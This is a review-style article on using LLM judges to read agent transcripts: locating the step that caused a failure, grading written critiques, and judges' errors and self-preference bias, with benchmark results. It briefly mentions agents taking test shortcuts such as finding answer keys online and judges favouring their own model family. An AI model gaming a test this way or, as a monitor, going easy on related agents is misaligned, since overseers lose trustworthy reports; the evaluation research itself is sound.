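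Some shortcuts might also work outside the test. An agent that reads a plot's labels from the script could do the same in a real laboratory, and this might help the scientist. But an agent that finds the answer key online has gained nothing it can use on a new problem. A reader needs the transcript to tell which kind of shortcut an agent took.

Some of the harms, however, are outcomes that a program could check. It could compare the refund in the final database with the correct amount and report the $100 difference. Supporters of scores can therefore turn many such discoveries into new measures, but someone has to discover the harm first.

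### Does reading transcripts add its own errors?

The last objection is that judges and rubrics have the same problems as benchmarks, since they too must be evaluated, and that having strong models read very long transcripts costs money that could pay for more runs or tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that finding one specific behaviour in a fixed text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is a poor agent can still be a competent reader. They add that a judge reads each transcript only a few times, and that reading a few runs closely is more informative than doing extra runs.

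Their figures support part of this. Two judges found nearly all the faulty airline tasks, but between a quarter and a third of their flags were wrong. The study is convincing because people then checked each task, which is practical for 50 tasks but much less so for thousands of transcripts. The claim about cost may well be right, but they give no figures for it.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that how much error is tolerable depends on the purpose. People looking for rare disasters, such as a deleted database, can accept many false alarms because they can check each one and need only a few confirmed cases. But to link a behaviour to success or failure, they need to know both how many flags are false and how many cases the judge missed.

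Several of the people making this case also build the tools. They include staff of Transluce, which makes Docent, and of UK AISI and Meridian Labs, which built Inspect Scout. Another works at Apollo Research, which has its own transcript-analysis product. The paper calls for investment in such tools. Mohl and colleagues, who tested Inspect Scout scanners, include two UK AISI researchers. These ties are a reason to look for outside confirmation. For the airline tasks, the Amazon team had independently flagged 20 of the 25 by hand, but no comparable outside check exists for the persuasion rates.

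## Whether a judge finds the step that caused the failure

A judge can flag a faulty task or a broken rule without identifying a specific step, but a developer who wants to repair the agent also needs to know which step made the run fail. In failure attribution, the judge reads the transcript of a failed run and names this decisive error step and, when several agents work together, the agent responsible.

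### Two definitions of the decisive error step

Write a run as a sequence of steps s1, s2, …, sT, and let Ω be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return, which is the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails:

t* = min { t : Ω(s1 … st, then C) = 0 for every continuation C }

The builders of Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses, looked for the earliest step whose correction would have rescued the run. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, state this formally. In the same notation:

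i* = min { i : Ω(the run with step i corrected and the later steps played out afresh) = 1 }

Under the rescue definition, the step that caused the failure in the refund run is step 5. If the agent had offered 48 dollars for the glass bottle then, it would presumably have gone on to return the right item. The point of no return came at step 6, when the tool recorded the return of the steel bottle (assuming the shop can't undo a return). Until then, the agent had only made an offer and could still have noticed the wrong price. A judge that names step 5 is therefore right only under the rescue definition.

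The choice of definition can also change which agent is at fault. Chen and colleagues describe a team in which one agent invents a fact and, two steps later, an agent responsible for catching such errors lets it through. They blame the checker because the team could still have recovered until then. Under the rescue definition, the agent that invented the fact is at fault, because its step came first and correcting it would also have saved the run.

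Both definitions are hard to apply literally. An agent that submits an answer only at the end could in principle rethink everything before then, so the point of no return would nearly always be the final step. Yet in two of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, most of the labelled steps come early, so their annotators must have considered which recoveries were realistic. Under the rescue definition, a harmless step can count as the cause by chance. If the refund agent confuses the bottles only half the time, correcting the harmless slip at step 3 and rerunning the rest would "rescue" the run half the time.

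Some runs contain two independent errors, such as a wrong item and a forgotten request, so no single correction would make the run succeed. For those runs, *DCFA* defines the decisive error as the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

### Scoring the answer

Exact-step accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge names the labelled step. Accuracy within r steps also counts near misses:

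accuracy within r = (runs where |named step − labelled step| ≤ r) / (all runs)

Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge names the right agent, whichever step it chose.

Suppose a team of four agents fails after 30 steps, 12 of which the browsing agent took. Step 12 is labeled as the cause of the failure, but the judge names step 14. The browsing agent took both of these steps.

| Measure | The judge's answer | Chance that a randomly chosen step is right |
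|---|---|---|
| Exact step | Wrong | 1/30 = 3.3% |
| Within 3 steps | Right | 7/30 = 23.3% |
| Within 5 steps | Right | 11/30 = 36.7% |
| Agent | Right | 12/30 = 40% |

A judge can easily meet the looser measures by luck, especially in short runs. In a nine-step run, a random guess lands within three steps of the labeled step 44% to 78% of the time, depending on where that step is in the run. GPT-5.1's 79% by that measure on the short Who&When runs is therefore less impressive than it sounds.

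Agent accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Chen and colleagues found that agents acting on the outside world, such as by browsing the web or editing code, caused around half of the failures in their collection. In a system with one such agent, a judge could be right about half the time by always blaming it.

### Who&When

Who&When, which appeared in 2025, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For 126 of the runs, software had assembled a new team of agents for the task, and these runs average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from the hand-built Magentic-One team and average 51.6 steps. The benchmark's builders tried three ways of prompting a judge:

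- **All at once.** The judge reads the whole transcript and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads one more step at a time and stops when it decides that the decisive error has occurred.
- **Binary search.** The judge says which half of the transcript contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

Liao and colleagues compiled the percentage accuracies below from published results and their own reruns. They compared methods that do not use the correct answer to the task, and used GPT-4o as the base model in their own tests.

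| Method | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: exact step | Hand-built team: agent | Hand-built team: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 59.5 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 5.2 |
| Step by step | 28.3 | 17.8 | 34.3 | 6.9 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

On the short runs, none of the three methods found the exact step more often than a random guess. The 6.9% on the long runs is 4 runs out of 58. Reading everything at once was clearly the best way to identify the agent, but it gave no advantage in finding the step. The step-by-step judge may stop at an error that the agent later corrects, such as the missing "#" in the refund run.

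### Newer judges and better prompts

Judges have improved a great deal since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models by prompting them on part of Who&When. The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short runs and 28 long ones.

| Judge | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: exact step | Hand-built team: agent | Hand-built team: exact step |
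|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The differences between these models are mostly too small to matter, since Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 by only one of the long runs. Their improvement over GPT-4o is much larger, but agent accuracy on the short runs has hardly changed.

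The prompt can matter as much as the model. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran ten earlier methods under common conditions, giving the judge the correct answer to each task on Who&When. With the plain all-at-once prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the exact step in 39.7% of the short runs and 3.4% of the long ones. A prompt called A2P also has the judge read the complete transcript in one pass, but guides it through inferring a cause and predicting what a correction would have changed. With A2P, the same model reached 50.0% and 29.3%. A low score with a plain prompt is therefore poor evidence that a model can't do the task.

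CoLFA, the method that Luo and colleagues propose, changes what the judge reads. It keeps every step by the agent that produced the final result, then works backwards to find the other agents' steps that fed into that result. To find them, it follows handoffs and distinctive details (numbers, identifiers and quoted phrases) that recur in the transcript. It replaces passages that repeat earlier text with short references and adds a brief outline of the whole run. The judge then chooses among the selected steps in a single model call.

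With Sonnet 5.5, CoLFA scored 52.4% on the short runs and 32.8% on the long ones. Across all of Who&When, it beat the best earlier method by 3.3 points with one cheaper judge model and by 2.2 points with another, but both 95% confidence intervals include zero. Who&When has 184 runs, which is too few to distinguish between the leading methods.

Liao and colleagues built a more elaborate system. It traces information back from the step where the failure became visible, notes where errors entered, spread or were corrected, and separately looks for loops in which agents keep trying without progress. It then selects at most four candidate steps, and a judge considers what would happen if each were repaired. With GPT-4o and no access to the correct answer, the system found the step that caused the failure in 50.0% of the short runs and 32.8% of the long ones, close to what the newest judges achieve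 with simple prompts. It did worse with three newer open models, perhaps because its developers had tuned the prompts on GPT-4o.

### Scores across benchmarks

Accuracy varies so widely between benchmarks that a score means little without the name of its benchmark. The next table shows exact-step accuracy, in per cent, on five sets of failed runs. It compares a judge given the whole transcript and a plain prompt with the best method tested on the full set.

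| Failed runs | Average steps | Plain judge | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro (injected errors, text only) | 6 | 67 (Sonnet 5.5, on 128 runs) | 91 (RecordRoute) |
| Who&When, generated teams | 9 | 40 (Sonnet 5.5) | 55 (CoLFA) |
| TraceElephant | 27 | 28 | 33 (a judge that can rerun steps) |
| Who&When, hand-built team | 52 | 3 (Sonnet 5.5) | 36 (RAFFLES, which checks candidate steps in further calls) |
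| LongRCA Bench | 156 | 1 (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 24 (RCTA) |

The best result in the last row comes from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from 1,140 long failed runs. The table can't show how run length affects accuracy, because the rows use different judge models and definitions, and the judge was given the correct answer only in the Who&When and TraceElephant rows. No method finds the exact step in much more than half of the runs unless researchers injected the error.

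### Trained locators

Researchers can also train a system on labelled failures. *AgenTracer* trained a language model of 8 billion parameters this way, and it outperformed much larger models of its time on Who&When. Liao and colleagues list its exact-step accuracy as 37.3% on the short runs and 20.7% on the long ones. The newer judges that Zheng and colleagues tested score higher without such training.

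RecordRoute, which Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, introduced in November 2026, doesn't use a language model at all. It represents each step by the words and fragments of words it contains, weighted so that rare ones count more. It can therefore pick up on a tool's name or a piece of an error message. Each step i gets a score:

ρ(i) = w · φ(i)

Here φ(i) is the list of word features and w is a list of learned weights. For training, Duan and colleagues pair the labelled step with each of the other steps in the same run and adjust the weights so that the labelled step scores higher. At test time, RecordRoute selects the step with the highest score. Selecting the step and guessing the type of error together take about 9 milliseconds per run on an ordinary processor.

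RecordRoute, a system trained to find the step that caused a failure, identified the exact step in 90.9% of 6,257 runs from *Who&When Pro*, which creates failures by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error. For failures that arose naturally, its accuracy was 27.1% on TraceElephant and 37.5% on the 126 Who&When runs in CatchBench. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model with no training on the task, was correct on 23.9% of TraceElephant runs, about seven fewer runs than RecordRoute.

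Two of Duan and colleagues' checks help explain the drop. Always naming the last step is correct in 49.4% of the Who&When Pro runs but only 2.3% of the TraceElephant runs. RecordRoute was also still 86.8% accurate on Who&When Pro after the researchers masked the numbers and content words, leaving only punctuation, word lengths and common function words. Much of what it learned must therefore concern the form of the steps rather than their meaning.

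That kind of knowledge may not carry over to a new agent. When Duan and colleagues tested RecordRoute on agent frameworks that were absent from its training data, it found the right step in 49.0% of the runs, slightly less often than the last-step rule did. Half of those runs came from one framework, on which RecordRoute did badly. When each framework is weighted equally, RecordRoute found the right step 55.0% of the time, compared with 29.1% for the last-step rule.

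RecordRoute is more promising for shortlisting steps. In CatchBench, its top three steps included the labelled one in 77.8% of runs, compared with 34.6% for three random steps. These runs average nine steps, so the developer would still have to read about a third of each.

### Long transcripts and early errors

An early error is hard to find in a long run because its effects may appear much later. In LongRCA Bench, the labelled step comes a median of 48 steps before the end of the run. Chen and colleagues divided the decisive steps in their Magentic-One runs into early, middle and late thirds. Their judge found 8% of the early ones, 19% of the middle ones and 52% of the late ones. They suggest that a bad plan may cause no visible problem until later work fails, while a late error often leaves a clear contradiction or a failed command. Position made little difference to how often the judge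 found the step in their other two systems.

Accuracy falls on long runs partly because there are more steps to choose from. A random guess would be right about 1% of the time on LongRCA Bench, so 24% is far above chance, whereas the best score on the short Who&When runs is less than three times the random score. Even so, a developer who started reading at the step CoLFA named would usually start in the wrong place, because on LongRCA Bench its answer was within five steps of the label in only 33% to 36% of runs and was about 35 steps away on average.

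Irrelevant text also causes errors. When Luo and colleagues gave the judge the full transcript instead of condensed text from selected steps, with the same instructions, accuracy fell by about 4 points on LongRCA Bench and nearly 8 on Who&When. Accuracy was higher with the shortened text even though the selection included the labelled step only 79% of the time in LongRCA Bench's multi-agent runs, and the judge could not choose a step outside it.

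A long transcript also contains more harmless mistakes that a judge could blame for the failure. *DCFA* gives the example of a search that misses some information, after which another agent makes up the missing content. The made-up content is the decisive error because it is harder to detect and misleads every later step. The incomplete search is easy to spot, but the team could have run it again.

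### How much of the run is recorded

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not all of the input it received. A similar record of the refund run could show the judge the offer of 54 dollars but not the order details, which show that the glass bottle cost 48. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the 184 Who&When failures can't be attributed reliably from such a record.

TraceElephant was built to measure the effect and contains 220 failed runs from three systems: two teams of agents that do general research tasks, and a coding agent whose parts count as separate components. Software between each system and its language model captured every request and response, so the record includes the prompts, the messages each agent received, the replies from tools and the design of the system.

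Chen and colleagues then withheld parts of this record from a judge that could search the transcript for what it needed.

| What the judge could see | Agent accuracy | Exact-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system or task | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues describe the difference between the first and last rows as a 76% relative improvement in step accuracy. The absolute gain is 13 percentage points. This is still a large effect for a change that doesn't require a better judge, and people debugging their own agents can usually make it by logging the inputs.

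Other kinds of information helped less. When the judge didn't have the correct answer to the task, its exact-step accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.1%. Letting the judge rerun the system from suspected steps raised exact-step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means it found the exact step in about seven more runs. Reruns raised agent accuracy by less than a percentage point.

The full record also changed which simple prompt worked best. A judge found 28.1% of the decisive steps when it read everything at once, 16.7% when it read step by step, and 12.9% when it used binary search. Chen and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reading did worse because the input grew too long for the model to use well.

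People found the task difficult even with everything recorded. When the annotators first labelled the runs independently, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step. The step figure is just below the 0.667 needed for tentative conclusions. The annotators then settled uncertain cases together. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible causes, and that judges score badly largely because benchmarks accept only one.

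### What happens inside the judge

A judge might name the wrong step because it never detected the one that caused the failure, or because something went wrong between detecting it and answering. Zheng and colleagues tried to tell these possibilities apart in seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

As a language model reads a transcript, each layer computes lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of every step. The probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations to score how likely each step is to be the decisive one. It doesn't change the model, so if it finds the right step, the activations must contain information that helps identify that step, whatever answer the model writes.

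The probes were much more accurate than the models' own answers. The table shows exact-step accuracy on Who&When, in per cent, across the seven models, using the best of three prompts for each model.

| Method | Generated teams | Hand-built team |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt | 11–24 | 4–18 |
| Probe | 37–48 | 18–29 |
| Grafting | 22–38 | 11–29 |

Zheng and colleagues tried to get this information into the model's answer with a method called grafting. Language models contain many attention heads, components that determine which earlier text influences the next word. Using labelled runs, the researchers identified a few heads that tended to focus on the decisive step, and others that strongly influenced which step number the model wrote. On a new run, a vote among the first group selects a step, and the researchers adjust the second group to favour that step's number. Grafting beat the best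 prompt in every model on both sets of runs, but it usually did worse than the probe.

Zheng and colleagues overstate the difference between probe and prompt by calling it a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The probe learned from labelled failures and the prompted model had none, so the probe could have learned which kinds of step tend to be labelled as the cause, without the model having worked out what caused a particular failure. RecordRoute's results support this explanation, since it contains no language model yet scores 37.5% on short Who&When runs, about the same as the weakest probes. The stronger probes may be detecting something more, but the test sets are small, and each long run counts for 3.6 percentage points of accuracy.

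Grafting is better evidence because it changes the model's own answer, which shows that the signal can affect the output. But it too relies on labelled runs to choose the heads.

Zheng and colleagues also conclude that larger or more capable models don't consistently do better. That holds among the seven small models, where the 7-billion-parameter model found none of the decisive steps in the long runs with two of the three prompts, but not for the five recent commercial judges, which found 25% to 39% of those steps. The researchers couldn't probe the commercial judges because the developers don't release the models' activations, so the gap may be limited to small models.

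## Whether the written explanation is right

A judge that names step 5 of the refund run gets full marks for exact-step accuracy even if it wrongly says the money should have gone to a gift card. Measuring how often this happens requires scoring the text of the critique, which is harder than comparing step numbers because many different sentences can correctly describe the same mistake.

### Earlier ways of scoring a critique

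Researchers were testing the accuracy of LLM-written critiques before agents were common. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them. Contractors then compared several critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether it pointed out the known bug, missed anything serious or contained a made-up problem. They agreed with each other more on whether a critique included the known bug than on any other question.

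Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs, although CriticGPT invented problems and nitpicked more than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people alone. But critiques didn't significantly help contractors choose the correct one of two solutions to hard competition problems, where tests could show which worked. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic couldn't find those bugs either.

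Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, scored critiques claim by claim. Their method, MetaCritique, has GPT-4 split a critique into its smallest separate claims and compute

precision = true claims / all claims in the critique

recall = reference claims that the critique covers / all claims in the reference critique

GPT-4 also writes the reference critique. GPT-4's true-or-false decisions matched human labels on 85% to 89% of claims, about as often as another person's did.

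Suppose a judge writes at step 5 that the customer wants to return the glass bottle, that it cost 48 dollars, and that the agent should have offered a gift card. The first two claims are true, so precision is 67%, but the claim about the gift card is false, and it is the whole explanation. Counting claims works well for spotting invented facts, but it gives every claim equal weight, whether or not it explains the error.

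*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), the first large test of judges on agent runs, scored the judges' verdicts on success but not their explanations. It compared the verdicts of 12 judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge called successful had failed. The judges used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old.

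Lù and colleagues read some of the judges' written reasoning and found errors. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only put it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In another, an agent opened a product from the first row of a page but said it was in the second row, and the judge, which had no screenshot, accepted this statement. A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and a comparison of verdicts would count that as a success.

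### Counsel

Counsel, which Pisupati and colleagues published in June 2026, is the first public dataset in which people grade critiques of agent runs. The runs come from the τ-bench shop benchmark, which has 115 tasks, and DA-Code, which tests agents on data analysis. Some DA-Code tasks were unclear. One didn't say how to round prices, and the answer key rejected correct prices with two decimal places. The researchers therefore dropped the DA-Code tasks that two stronger models usually failed, which left 50.

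GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-235B served as agents in the shop, and Qwen3 alone did the coding. There were three judge settings: GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning effort, the same model with low effort, and Qwen3-235B, which has no separate reasoning stage. At least one judge flagged a step in 225 runs, 185 from the shop and 40 from DA-Code. Three data scientists, each with over ten years' experience, then gave every critique in those runs one of three labels:

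- **Spot on:** the place and the explanation are both right.
- **Poor reasoning but correct location:** the step contains an error, but the explanation is wrong or inadequate.
- **Should not have flagged:** the step contains no error.

Annotators have no label for a good explanation attached to the wrong step. If a judge flagged step 7 of the refund run and explained that the wrong bottle was being returned, annotators would presumably choose the third label, even though the explanation would help the developer.

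The table pools the published counts for each judge across agents and benchmarks.

| Judge | Critiques | Spot on | Right place, poor reason | Should not have flagged | Place right | Place and reason right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 430 | 250 | 112 | 68 | 84.2% | 58.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 453 | 157 | 109 | 187 | 58.7% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 148 | 68 | 32 | 87.1% | 59.7% |
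| All | 1,131 | 555 | 289 | 287 | 74.6% | 49.1% |

About half of the 1,131 critiques identified a real error and explained it correctly. The rest were split almost equally between critiques that explained a real error poorly and critiques that flagged a step that wasn't an error. When a judge did flag a real error, its explanation was poor about a third of the time (289 of 844).

Pisupati and colleagues report that their strongest judge scored about 88% on location and 65% on reasoning. No judge's pooled critiques reach both figures. Of the nine combinations of judge, agent and benchmark, Qwen3 judging its own model's runs in the shop came closest, with 77 of 87 critiques identifying the right location (88.5%) and 56 of those also giving the right reason (64.4% of the 87). On DA-Code, 19 of the same judge's 44 critiques (43%) were fully right. GPT-OSS-120B with high effort was more consistent,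 with 58% fully right in the shop and 60% on DA-Code. A developer who uses judges like these should expect somewhat under 60% of critiques to be fully right.

The best judge also depends on what the developer needs. Qwen3 has a slight lead in the last column, but GPT-OSS-120B with high effort produced 250 fully correct critiques, compared with 148 for Qwen3. Annotators graded only flagged steps, so the number of errors that all the judges missed is unknown.

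GPT-OSS-120B wrote about as many critiques with low effort as with high effort, so comparing the two rows shows fairly directly what extra reasoning does. With high effort, the number of good steps wrongly flagged as errors fell from 187 to 68, and the number of wholly right critiques rose from 157 to 250. The number of poorly reasoned critiques rose from 109 to 112 overall and from 7 to 15 on DA-Code, although Pisupati and colleagues say it fell on both benchmarks. Explanations improved in one sense, since the share of real errors with a poor explanation fell from 41% to 31%, but most of the benefit came from flagging fewer good steps.

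### What the annotators could see

The judges saw only the steps up to the one they were assessing. The annotators saw the whole run, including the judge's critiques of other steps, and this difference could bias the results in either direction. An agent may leave something out at one step and deal with it at the next. A judge can reasonably flag the omission, but an annotator who has read on will mark the flag as wrong. In one published example, a judge faulted a coding agent too early for a sensible intermediate step. On the other hand, an annotator who knows that a run ended badly may accept a vague complaint about the step where it started to go wrong.

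The annotators also read each critique and judged whether it was right without first writing their own diagnosis. Counsel therefore measures how often experts accept a judge's explanation, which could be more often than they would have reached it themselves. An experiment with CriticGPT gives some idea of how much a critique can change a reader's mind. McAleese and colleagues took ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless and showed other contractors critiques that found fault with them. In 24% of cases, the contractors said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When a second contractor rated such answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. Much of the gap may come from real problems that the first contractor overlooked, and the critic had also selected the answers it thought were faulty. The experiment can't separate those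 effects from persuasion.

Dong and colleagues avoided this problem in their audit of benchmark failures by hiding the models' answers from the human reviewers. Hiding the critiques from reviewers for even a tenth of Counsel's runs would show how much reading them raised the acceptance rates. This would take longer than grading existing critiques, which took about 20 minutes per shop run and 30 per DA-Code run.

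The alpha of 0.78 is weaker evidence of agreement between annotators than it seems. All three annotators graded the same 15 runs, which would contain about 75 critiques at the average rate. A single annotator graded each of the other 210 runs, and a senior annotator reviewed some of the decisions. The alpha also combines all three labels, so annotators could agree almost perfectly on which flags were false and still differ on when an explanation becomes inadequate. The figures for reasoning depend heavily on that second distinction, which separates the 555 critiques from the 289, but Pisupati and colleagues don't report agreement on it separately.

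"Poor reasoning" also covers both inadequate and false explanations. If the critique of step 5 says only "The agent's offer looks wrong", a developer would have to go back to the transcript to find out why. The false explanation "The agent should have offered a gift card" would lead them to rewrite the refund policy. Counsel's counts don't show how many of the 289 were of each kind.

Current judges may well do better, but nobody has yet graded the critiques of newer commercial models in the same way. The researchers chose open models from 2025 so that anyone could reuse the data.

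### Comparing a diagnosis with a reference

Once people have agreed on a reference explanation for a failure, a model can compare any number of new diagnoses with it. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,821 runs on six kinds of task, including text adventures, simulated household chores, shopping and group travel planning. They asked two models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1, three separate questions about each run: whether the agent could have done better, which steps held it back, and what went wrong at those steps.

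For the last question, the model received the correct range of steps and the information that the agent had performed poorly in it. It chose a failure mode from a list and explained the failure in one sentence. A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded the sentence against the reference:

- **2:** it describes the same root cause and the same mistake.
- **1:** it finds the right general area but misses the specific cause or the correct action.
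- **0:** it describes a different failure or is too vague to be informative.

Huang and colleagues halve these grades, so the averages run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw room for improvement | 0.949 | 0.941 |
| Coverage of the reference steps | 0.487 | 0.542 |
| Chose the right failure mode | 0.451 | 0.558 |
| Explanation: words shared with the reference (F1) | 0.339 | 0.330 |
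| Explanation: model's grade | 0.597 | 0.754 |

The first question was easy. In the text adventures, for example, the prompt gave the agent's score and the maximum possible. The grades for explanations are harder to interpret because partial matches earn half marks. GPT-4.1's average of 0.754 means that anywhere from 51% to 75% of its explanations could have been fully right. For Qwen3-32B, the range is 19% to 60%.

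The averages also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-4.1 scored 0.811 on shopping and 0.289 on travel planning, where the errors were subtle and the agents usually came close to succeeding.

Ranking by shared words would put Qwen3-32B slightly ahead of GPT-4.1, but the grader scored GPT-4.1 much higher. The grader's ranking is more believable because two good explanations of the bottle mix-up may share few words. Explanations also matched the reference more often than failure modes did. On the text adventures, GPT-4.1 scored 0.742 for its explanations but chose the right failure mode only 43.8% of the time. Atla also found that people wrote similar critiques but couldn't agree on an error type.

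Few diagnoses survived all three questions in sequence. Huang and colleagues counted the location as right if the model's range of steps overlapped the reference closely enough:

overlap = steps in both ranges / steps in either range ≥ 0.6

For either model, fewer than 30% of runs passed all three checks of detection, location and explanation. The researchers call diagnosis the main bottleneck, but their figures for single-step errors suggest that location is a larger one. Of 3,302 test cases where the model detected a failure, only 745 also had the right location, and 363 of those had the right explanation. The overlap rule is very strict for single-step errors. A model that answers "steps 5 to 6" when the reference is step 5 scores 0.5 and fails, even if it explains the mistake perfectly.

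Huang and colleagues report no comparison between the grader's marks and human marks. They did check a separate set of rules for deciding whether an agent later avoided a past mistake. Those rules were right in 81.8% of the cases on which a person and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed, with a kappa of 0.538. This result doesn't measure how well Claude grades explanations.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also helped to write the reference explanations. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash each annotated the runs, and a human expert settled their disagreements about the most important failures. If Claude misread a run and the expert didn't correct it, the grader would probably give higher scores to models that made the same mistake. This would affect the comparison between Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 less than the absolute scores, since neither is a Claude model.

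### Checking models that grade explanations

An easier check is to repeat the grading with another model. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* uses GPT-5.1 to score written reasons and proposed corrections from 1 to 10 against human ones. The ranking of the judges stayed much the same with GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. That supports the ranking, but it doesn't show that a reason with a score of 8 is correct, because all three graders could overrate fluent explanations.

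Most comparisons with human judgment come from related tasks. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that choose the better of two answers, and measured how often a correct choice came with a reason that identified the actual error. On hard items, the share ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5, with wide uncertainty because the samples were small. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence of a correct explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the reasons in this study too, and agreed with a human annotator on 91.7% of 120 of them (kappa 0.826). Whenever they disagreed, the grader had rejected a reason that the annotator accepted, so if anything it was too strict. However, the annotator had seen the grader's answers, which probably raised the agreement.

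*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compares model graders with 12 people on 24 explanations of software failures. Agreement was high on whether an explanation gave the cause and pointed to a fix, but lower on whether it was brief enough. This is encouraging for diagnoses, though 24 explanations is a very small sample.

Results on agent runs are weaker. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) tests an LLM judge that assigns failure modes to agent runs, using 16 definitions with examples. Across 182 runs, the judge's labels agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.51. Small changes to the instructions had large effects. For the failure mode "agent timeout", the original short definition gave a kappa of 0.48. A longer instruction that ranked timeouts above other failures reduced kappa to 0 because the judge stopped using the label.

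*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how much instructions can contribute to a disagreement. Twelve models solved maths word problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer was correct and, if not, whether the model had noticed an important detail and then dropped or misused it. Native speakers answered the same questions about 179 of the transcripts. They agreed with the judge almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (a kappa of 0.93) but hardly at all on the reason for errors (0.09).

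When Beesetty had a second group of native speakers review the wrong answers, the two groups agreed at a kappa of 0.66, so the reason doesn't seem to have been just a matter of opinion. The judge's original prompt had defined the mistake more broadly than the instructions for people and hadn't included their example. Given the human instructions word for word, the same model agreed with the second group at 0.64, up from 0.15 on the same transcripts, excluding cases that either called unclear. The people and the model may have agreed partly because they all followed the same example, so the result is better evidence that they read the question the same way than that they read it correctly. Still, a developer who finds a judge's explanations poor should compare its instructions with those given to the human graders before looking for a better model.

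Some of the remaining disagreement came from a mistranslated problem. It asks what share of a group of puppies have spots, and the correct answer is 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the words "with spots" for one owner's 702 puppies, which changes the answer to 11%. Models that answered 11% had solved the translated problem correctly, but the judge followed the answer key and marked them wrong. In 27 of 32 cases, it explained that the model had noticed a detail and then mishandled it. The two groups of native speakers gave that explanation in only 4 and 8 cases. A judge that relies on a faulty answer key for an agent task, like those in τ-bench Airline, could similarly describe a mistake the agent didn't make.

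### Judges and their own model family

Judges may also be more lenient towards models from their own family (self-preference). A judge could overlook errors by a related agent, and a grader could favour explanations by a related judge. Most research on self-preference covers scores and choices between answers, and little of it covers written diagnoses.

Pisupati and colleagues tested whether judges flagged a smaller share of steps when the agent came from their own model family, and found no significant difference. But flag rates also depend on how many mistakes the agents made. A judge could overlook some of a related agent's errors and still flag it more often if that agent made more errors. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) raises the same general problem, citing evidence that simple comparisons can mix bias with real differences in quality.

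Using two judges helps. *GAUGE* (2026) compares a judge based on Claude Opus 4.8 with one based on GPT-5.5, both scoring customer-facing agents on a seven-point scale:

effect = (Opus score − GPT score for Claude agents) − (Opus score − GPT score for other agents)

Subtracting the second bracket removes any general difference in strictness between the judges, which leaves 0.75 points. Either judge could be biased, since a GPT judge that was unfairly hard on Claude agents would produce the same number. The two judges still ranked the agents almost identically, so the bias matters more for absolute scores than for choosing between agents.

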